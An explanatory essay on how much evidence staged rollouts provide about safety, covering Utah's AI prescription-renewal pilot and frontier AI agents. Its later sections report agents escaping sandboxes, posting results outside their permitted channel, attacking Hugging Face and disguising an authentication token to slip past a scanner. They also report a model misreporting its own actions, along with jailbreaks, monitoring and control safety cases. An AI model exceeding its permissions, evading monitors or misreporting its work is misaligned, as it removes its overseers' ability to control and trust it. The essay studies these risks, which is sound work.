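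Later evidence is strongest on whether patients get screened at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist. That is a large benefit, and software that misses some cases can still find more disease than an examination most patients never have. But the trial was not designed to measure how many cases the software misses in routine use. Measuring that would require specialists to re-examine patients the software had cleared, which clinics have little reason to do.

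### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic began without a comparable trial of AI prescription refills. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. But treating a new complaint is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own legal restrictions on AI prescribing and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

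The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It covers Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of 192 drugs. The AI may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

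A patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is still working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Conflicting or complicated cases go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also request a doctor. Renewals reach the pharmacy marked as coming from an AI system.

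Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement requires much less, a check of the first 250 patients in total:

| Phase | Patients | When doctors review the AI's decisions | Upper bound on the error rate if the phase has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
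| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for a monthly sample of 5 to 10% | Depends on the sample |

The bounds are at 95 per cent confidence and treat each patient as one independent test. Even 250 cases without an error in phase 1 would be compatible with three errors in the next 250.

The bound is much weaker for any one class of drug. The list has nine classes, and if the 250 patients were spread evenly among them, each class would have about 28. Even if there were no errors among those 28, the error rate for that class could still be about 10 per cent. Most of the 192 drugs would have one or two patients, or none.

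The drugs on the list carry very different risks. They include vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. Excluding controlled substances reduces the risk of abuse but not these dangers. Refusing a renewal can also do harm, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. If most renewals are for low-risk drugs, the overall error rate could be low even if errors are common for the riskier ones.

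### What the first results measure

After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to doctors, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious. Of every 100 requests, doctors therefore agreed with about 65 renewals, questioned 6 or 7, and considered 19 escalations justified and 9 unnecessary.

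The zero-failure bound therefore doesn't apply until someone defines failure. The failure rate for renewals is 9 per cent if every request for more information counts, but there may have been no failures if only serious harm does.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a more favourable figure. When the first doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor didn't review renewals that the first had approved. If second doctors had questioned even 5 per cent of those, they would have added almost as many objections as the procedure removed.

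A State of Utah presentation reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the 9 per cent is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. But the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer might not know about it either and approve the renewal too.

Access to the patient's medical record would expose some of these errors. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require such access for the pilot, and the state later listed improved record requirements among its changes to the pilot. The state also arranged an independent evaluation, which was needed because the published results came from Doctronic's own doctors.

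In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking it to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable defence of phase 1, but it didn't address whether the later phases would be safe.

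The department added that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each reduction in oversight. The agreement doesn't define consistent safety. It lists benchmarks such as the AI's approval rate and its agreement with doctors, but sets no thresholds, so the state could accept 91 per cent agreement or demand 99 after seeing the results. The IDx-DR trial is the better model because its developers could not change the threshold afterwards.

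The state has relaxed oversight more slowly than the agreement's patient counts might suggest. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. By early November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). No published results yet show how the AI performs when its decisions take effect before a doctor sees them.

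### Later pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots and adjusted their terms. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe eight acne creams and gels to new patients. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 per cent a month. A doctor chosen by the Medical Licensing Board will oversee the reviews. A hundred cases without an error rule out only error rates above 3 per cent. The likely harm is dry or peeling skin, so it makes sense to require less evidence for these drugs than for blood thinners, although Utah has not published a calculation linking the size of a phase to the severity of harm.

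August AI's pilot covers renewals, as Doctronic's does. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its system screens for suicide risk, and the company needs the regulators' written approval before it can reduce human oversight. Requiring written approval is clearly better than relying on a patient count, provided the regulators decide beforehand what results would justify approval.

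### How soon harm appears, and who can undo it

| System | Unit of exposure | When harm becomes visible | Who may be able to correct an error | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Miles | Usually at once | Nobody, once a crash is unavoidable | California's list of changes needing approval omits new driving software |
| Delivery drone | Flight hours | Usually at once | A pilot, if the link works and there is time | The FAA must approve changes to a certified design |
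| Eye screening | Patients, with and without disease | Often months or years later | A specialist, or next year's screening | Significant changes need FDA review, unless it has approved a plan for them |
| Prescription renewal | Renewals of each drug | Hours to months later, if anyone makes the connection | A pharmacist, doctor or patient | Utah must approve changes to the written protocol |

A delay between error and harm gives people time to intervene, but it also makes a system look safer early on than it is. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 prescriptions evenly over a month, and ten of them cause harm that appears at a random time in the following 90 days. On average, fewer than two of the ten cases would have appeared by the end of the month. A regulator who approved the next phase then would be doing so before most of the harm from those prescriptions was visible.

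Medical harm is also harder to trace than a crash. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who is taken to hospital with internal bleeding may never contact the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious incident, which was weak evidence that none had occurred. Contacting every patient after 30 and 90 days would give a better count of adverse outcomes.

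Once doctors review only a sample, they will also miss many individual errors. If ten renewals in 10,000 are dangerous and doctors review a random 10 per cent, they have a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten. If they review 5 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent. Reviewing every renewal of a high-risk drug and fewer renewals of vitamins would use the same doctors' time better.

Software changes weaken the evidence for medical systems, as they do for cars. The FDA can approve in advance a developer's plan for changing its software and testing the changes. Doctronic's agreement allows regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but doesn't require doctors to check another 250 patients after an update. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may substantially change a system after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it first received.

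Doctronic is already discussing one such change. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many escalations too cautious. This could help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the 91 per cent agreement comes from the more cautious version. The first results included 19 justified escalations for every nine unnecessary ones, and a less cautious version might also approve some of the renewals that were rightly escalated.

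## AI models and agents: staged release and the search for a mile

Utah could count prescriptions because Doctronic's system does one job. A general-purpose AI model may explain a tax form, rewrite a shop's payment software and look for security flaws in a network. For longer jobs it usually works as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps by running commands and using other software, without anyone checking each step. Developers release such models in stages, as robotaxi companies do with cars, but it is much less clear what they should count.

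### Choosing the first users

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text.

The limits on releasing AI models in 2026 are mostly about computer security. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

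OpenAI limited another model that year because it was unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one test it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It then posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been instructed to post them only on the company's internal chat.

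OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused use of the model, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. Then it restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The small stage had worked as intended by revealing a fault while few people were using the model. But the model's effects still spread beyond those users. Outsiders saw the GitHub post before OpenAI withdrew it, and several used its method in their own work.

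OpenAI limited both the development and the internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it restricted the model's network and tool access during development. Before more employees could use Astra, the model also had to pass OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

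On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the general rollout two days later, but only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced security features (Fortune, 2026). The extra safety work addressed both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

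In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model had got worse at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. She said it sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe.

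A developer worried about misuse has to choose users by their intentions. If it is worried about unreliability, it should choose users who will notice a mistake, can undo it and have little to lose. These criteria can conflict. A bank's security team is a good choice for a model that criminals would want, but a poor choice for an agent that sometimes exceeds its permissions, because a bank has a lot to lose.

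The two kinds of stage also produce different evidence. If forty vetted companies use a model for a year without misusing it, that shows almost nothing about whether the public would misuse it, because the public includes the people the vetting kept out. A year without accidents at the same companies is more useful evidence, at least for other customers who give the model similar tasks.

### When the test track leaks

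OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's training and controls in the products.

The research stage is supposed to work like a closed test track. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable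 models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Even before release, an AI model that escapes its sandbox can harm people far away, whereas a prototype car on a fenced track can hurt only people nearby. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox. Their failure to escape is useful evidence, but only about the attacks they tried.

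### Ten thousand clean tasks

If a developer gives an agent 10,000 tasks and finds no serious failure, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate at most at about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A popular service could handle a million tasks a day, so the test covers about 14 minutes of such use. At the upper bound, the service would have about 300 serious failures a day.

The developer would need three million tasks without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The confidence-horizon method doesn't help much either. Few people would be 90 per cent sure that a general-purpose agent would never fail. Even an assessor who was that sure, and who accepted a 5 per cent risk, could allow only another 30,000 tasks, which the service would complete in 43 minutes.

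Even the figure of 300 depends on what the tasks were and how well the developer checked them:

| The 10,000 clean tasks | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples of real use, with every failure noticed | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| The same, but reviewers notice only half of all failures | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| 100 scenarios run 100 times each, where the scenario alone decides the result | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

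Andrej Karpathy, who led work on Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, thinks AI agents will become reliable as slowly as self-driving cars have. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he called this process a "march of nines". Getting a demonstration to work 90 per cent of the time is the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also uses self-driving cars as a model for AI in safety-critical work. Developers have to learn from real operation, which they can expand only as reliability improves.

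Patel gave Karpathy the common reply that self-driving took so long because its failures are so harmful. Mistakes in many AI tasks do little harm. A bad email draft wastes a minute, and a programmer can often reverse a bad change to a program. Karpathy answered that mistakes in serious software can also do great harm, for instance when they create security holes. Both points seem right, which is a reason to count failures separately for emails and payment systems.

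AI services can also accumulate evidence faster than cars. Waymo needed years to drive 271 million miles, whereas a service with a million tasks a day would complete 30 million in a month. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in ten million. If the model stayed the same and people noticed its failures, a developer could build a strong record within weeks of launch.

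### A task, an action or an hour

Tasks vary more than miles do. One task may be a two-line question and another a week of programming, so a developer could make its failure rate look better just by adding easy questions to the total.

Counting actions, such as individual commands, would correct for some of this. If the 10,000 tasks took 20 actions each, the developer has 200,000 actions without a failure, and the bound is 1.5 failures per 100,000 actions. A job of 5,000 actions could still fail up to 7 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the thousandth action is as safe as the tenth, but OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so a record of short tasks is not enough to establish how safe long ones are.

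A failure may also not be visible in any single action. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the long-running model tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an authentication token, a digital key. The model then split the key into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them as it ran, so the scanner did not detect the key. OpenAI concluded that it had to judge the full sequence of actions in a session, called a trajectory.

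Hours are no better as a unit, because a faster model does more in an hour and a hundred copies can share the work. The best unit for accident statistics is probably the completed session, with sessions grouped by length and by what the agent was able to change. Grouping by what it could change matters because a thousand sessions in which an agent could only read files provide very little evidence about a session in which it can delete them.

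### What counts as a failure

Crashes are fairly easy to define, though people argue about the minor ones. The GitHub incident is harder to classify. The agent had found a better way to train a small language model, and the public instructions for that exercise asked participants to post their results on GitHub. But the agent broke out of a sandbox to publish something it should have kept inside the company. A reviewer who graded only the result, without checking the agent's permissions, would record a serious failure as a success.

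Severity is just as hard to judge. After OpenAI improved its monitoring, it rated every action the monitor still missed as low severity. In one, the agent tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. A robotaxi company would probably want to log that as a near miss, since the timeout prevented the harm rather than the agent's judgement.

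Different definitions can reverse a comparison between models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests with decoys, in which an agent could attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the opposite ranking in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

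After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built tests in which an agent could attack decoy security systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but the zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because even after 100 runs with no attacks the true rate could still be 3 per cent.

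### No human crash rate

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes and surveys estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often employees exceed their permissions, delete the wrong files or give a false account of their work. OpenAI therefore compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can easily be safer than its predecessor without being safe enough.

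The best-known human yardstick for agents measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

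If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a hypothetical model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours. These two values make β about 0.86. To find the task length at which the model would fail only 3 times in 10,000, one can extend the same curve, and the answer is about three seconds.

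That figure is not credible, because METR fits the curve in the range where models succeed on some tasks and fail on others. The curve therefore contains almost no information about failure rates of a few in 10,000. The 2025 study had 170 tasks, so a model that completed every one could still fail nearly 2 per cent of similar tasks. Running the same tasks again would not add new kinds of task.

METR's time horizons also measure the wrong kind of failure for this purpose. An agent that gives up on a task counts as a failure even if it harms nobody, while one that finishes the task by breaking out of its sandbox may count as a success. Time horizons help forecast what agents will be able to do, and therefore how much damage they could do, but not how often they will cause it.

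### Copies of one model

Waymo's cars share software, so they can make the same mistakes. Copies of an AI model have even more in common, and they may also communicate. When OpenAI tests its sandboxes, it has teams of models try to contact other agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 working copies join in an attack. If each copy is a separate trial, the failure rate is 60 per cent. If the copies influenced one another, the episode may be closer to a single trial with a single failure, which is too little to calculate a useful rate. The same problem would have made a clean record before the attack look better than it was, because 1,000 copies that behave well because none of them has yet suggested an attack do not provide 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

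One company's model can also influence another's. After OpenAI's model posted its training method on GitHub, the company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise. Opus found the post, used the method and credited it. That was harmless, but an agent could just as easily learn a way around a restriction.

### A record that lasts a few weeks

GPT-6.1 Astra's problems came to light less than four weeks after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went on sale. The two models shared a name and most of their history, but the newer one was worse at the things that make an agent safe to leave unsupervised. An assessor who carried over GPT-6 Astra's clean record would have been too optimistic. The conservative methods for assessing a new software version require the assessor to state how confident they are that it is no worse than the old one. This case is a reason to be cautious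 in stating that confidence for AI models.

OpenAI hopes to train further models from GPT-6.1 Astra's base. Some of what it learned about that base may carry over to them, but much of a model's behaviour as an agent comes from later training.

The system around a model changes too. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious, then kept tuning them to interrupt users less. Even if the model stays the same, a looser monitor may allow actions that the earlier one would have stopped, so the record has to include which monitor was in use.

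### Users who want it to fail

Mileage statistics treat the next trip as a random draw from ordinary driving. That works badly for a system that some people deliberately attack. A weakness that appears in one ordinary request out of a billion may appear in every request from someone who knows how to trigger it.

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its restrictions, in this case to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

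Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and OpenAI can block an account that keeps trying. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. The protection therefore depends on what a determined person can achieve against the whole service. Developers investigate this by paying skilled testers to attack it, and ordinary use by even a million customers adds very little to that evidence.

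### Failures that nobody sees

A robotaxi crash leaves visible damage and usually a witness, but an agent may enter a wrong figure in a spreadsheet or copy data to the wrong place and then report that everything went well. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions therefore matters a great deal. If the agent is more likely to give a misleading account when something has gone wrong, reviewers may miss most of the worst failures.

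OpenAI was lucky that its long-running model wrote openly that it was getting around the scanner, both to the user and in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). Monitors can catch such behaviour if models keep writing it down. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now recommends hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders used in training, so that models do not learn to disguise it.

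Outsiders see much less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. No court has tested the claim yet. Even if it is accurate, calculating an incident rate would also require the total number of sessions.

Noticing a failure also helps only if somebody can stop it in time. OpenAI can halt its research agents within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports. In that time, an agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more. When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in the company's own apps, it may ask the user to review the action. For customers who connect their software directly to the model, the task stops. Stopping is the agent's version of a minimal risk condition, but it can itself cause harm, as it can when a car stops in its lane.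 An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable.

### Does the model behave the same outside the test?

An ordinary car does not know whether it is on a test track. A language model can often tell that a task is artificial, perhaps because the company in it has an implausible name or the files are too tidy. It may then act differently. (Volkswagen's diesel cars did something like this in emissions tests, but its engineers had programmed them to.)

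OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them. But a model's failure rate in a test may be higher or lower than its failure rate in service, so the test rate can't simply be used as an estimate of the other.

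More realistic tests help for a while, but newer models may detect a test setting that earlier ones did not, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests and checking them against real use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can learn more from each test question by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model gives a particular harmful response to it. If a model answers a dangerous question safely 9,999 times out of 10,000, a single trial would almost certainly look clean, but the elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would still show the risk.

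They estimate this probability for a modest number of queries and look at the highest values. The maximum rises fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −log p falls roughly as a power of n. Plotting −log p against n on log-log axes therefore gives a roughly straight line, which can be extended to forecast p for much larger numbers of queries.

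Suppose, to take invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and it should fall by another third with each tenfold increase:

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
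| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the first 1,000 questions once would very probably have shown no failures. The developer still learns from the forecast that, among a million users' questions, some will be quite likely to produce the response.

Jones and colleagues forecast model behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. They tested the forecasts over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to make them. This method improves on counting failures because it provides information even when no failures have been seen. It works only if the test queries resemble those in service. The sample won't include a new kind of prompt invented by an attacker, and a fault that gives no sign in the first thousand queries won't affect the forecast. Long agent sessions are harder, because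 estimating a small probability may take many expensive runs.

### Replaying real use

Developers can make the queries realistic by using real ones. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, OpenAI (2025) took past conversations with users, removed the old model's answer and had a new model write its own. Graders then checked the new answers for bad behaviour before the new model's release. Real conversations tend to be more ordinary than invented tests, so they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

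OpenAI later applied the idea to its long-running agent. It replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, which helped justify restoring access.

The replay is biased, however, because engineers had designed the safeguards after studying such incidents. The safeguards need to handle these incidents well, but success on them is weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures. Replays of agents are also inexact. Once the agent acts differently from the original run, the recording no longer contains the response to its action, and the test environment has to supply one. OpenAI acknowledges that its reconstructions were imperfect and that the model might not attempt the same thing twice. Waymo had a similar difficulty when it simulated the seconds after a test driver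 took over, but an agent's session may continue for days after it departs from the record.

### Safety cases for models

Since none of these methods is enough alone, several researchers want developers to combine them in a safety case, as robotaxi companies do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) announced a report on the danger that a model might hide its abilities and aims from its overseers. Researchers from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, helped write the report.

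The institute's researchers have since worked out what particular safety arguments would need. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secrets. The developer argues that its controls would stop the agent whether or not it is trustworthy. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data in a copy of the workplace. The safety case depends on three claims: the testers got the best possible attacks out of the model, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer was cautious in estimating the probability of a leak from the test results.

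These claims address two gaps in the mileage argument. The evidence doesn't depend on typical behaviour, because the testers' model is adversarial by design, and the case has to justify the step from test to deployment. But the case is a sketch for a hypothetical agent, and the first claim gets harder to defend as models get better at finding attacks that no tester would think of.

Another proposal from the institute, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), relies on training a model to be honest by having copies of it argue against each other. It claims, among other things, that the setting where the model is deployed can tolerate some errors. That seems wise, since no test on the scale of 10,000 tasks could support a claim that the model makes no errors. But it limits the argument to uses such as research advice, where occasional errors are acceptable.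 Even one unauthorised transfer of secrets may be unacceptable.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want AI developers to draw more on the established practice of safety-critical industries. OpenAI shares this aim but is more doubtful about achieving it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and warns that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complicated behaviour.

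OpenAI's proposal applies to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Before starting or continuing a large run, the team would have to show how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary for a Chinese financial site, another employee must then look for flaws in the team's argument and write a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Any senior leader on the review panel can veto the run.

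The rules still apply once training starts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the discovery should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI would also publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

The individual vetoes look stronger than Waymo's published process, in which reviewers weigh all the criteria together. The dissenting report is also a good safeguard against the confirmation bias that worries Leveson. But everyone involved would work for OpenAI, and the company could change the rules. As The Indian Express points out, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, where a general-purpose agent meets the widest variety of tasks.

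Outside assessors may fill some of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward attempts to undermine oversight, that strong tests do not provoke such attempts, that models have made none during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind one. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a log showing no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

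Apollo will be able to examine unreleased models and training data and run its own tests, which goes further than TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's procedures. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Thezvi objects that Apollo will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

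On 30 November OpenAI proposed another way to decide on the next stage. Developers would agree on limits to how capable their models may become and move past a limit only after showing sufficient safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing different companies' models on a common scale, using perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests.

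Such a limit would apply before a model has any users, so it could cover the research stage, where the Hugging Face attack began. Caution would also put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had accepted the same limit. But perplexity doesn't measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions. Two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in how often they do this, as GPT-6 Astra and the version that OpenAI cancelled may well have done.
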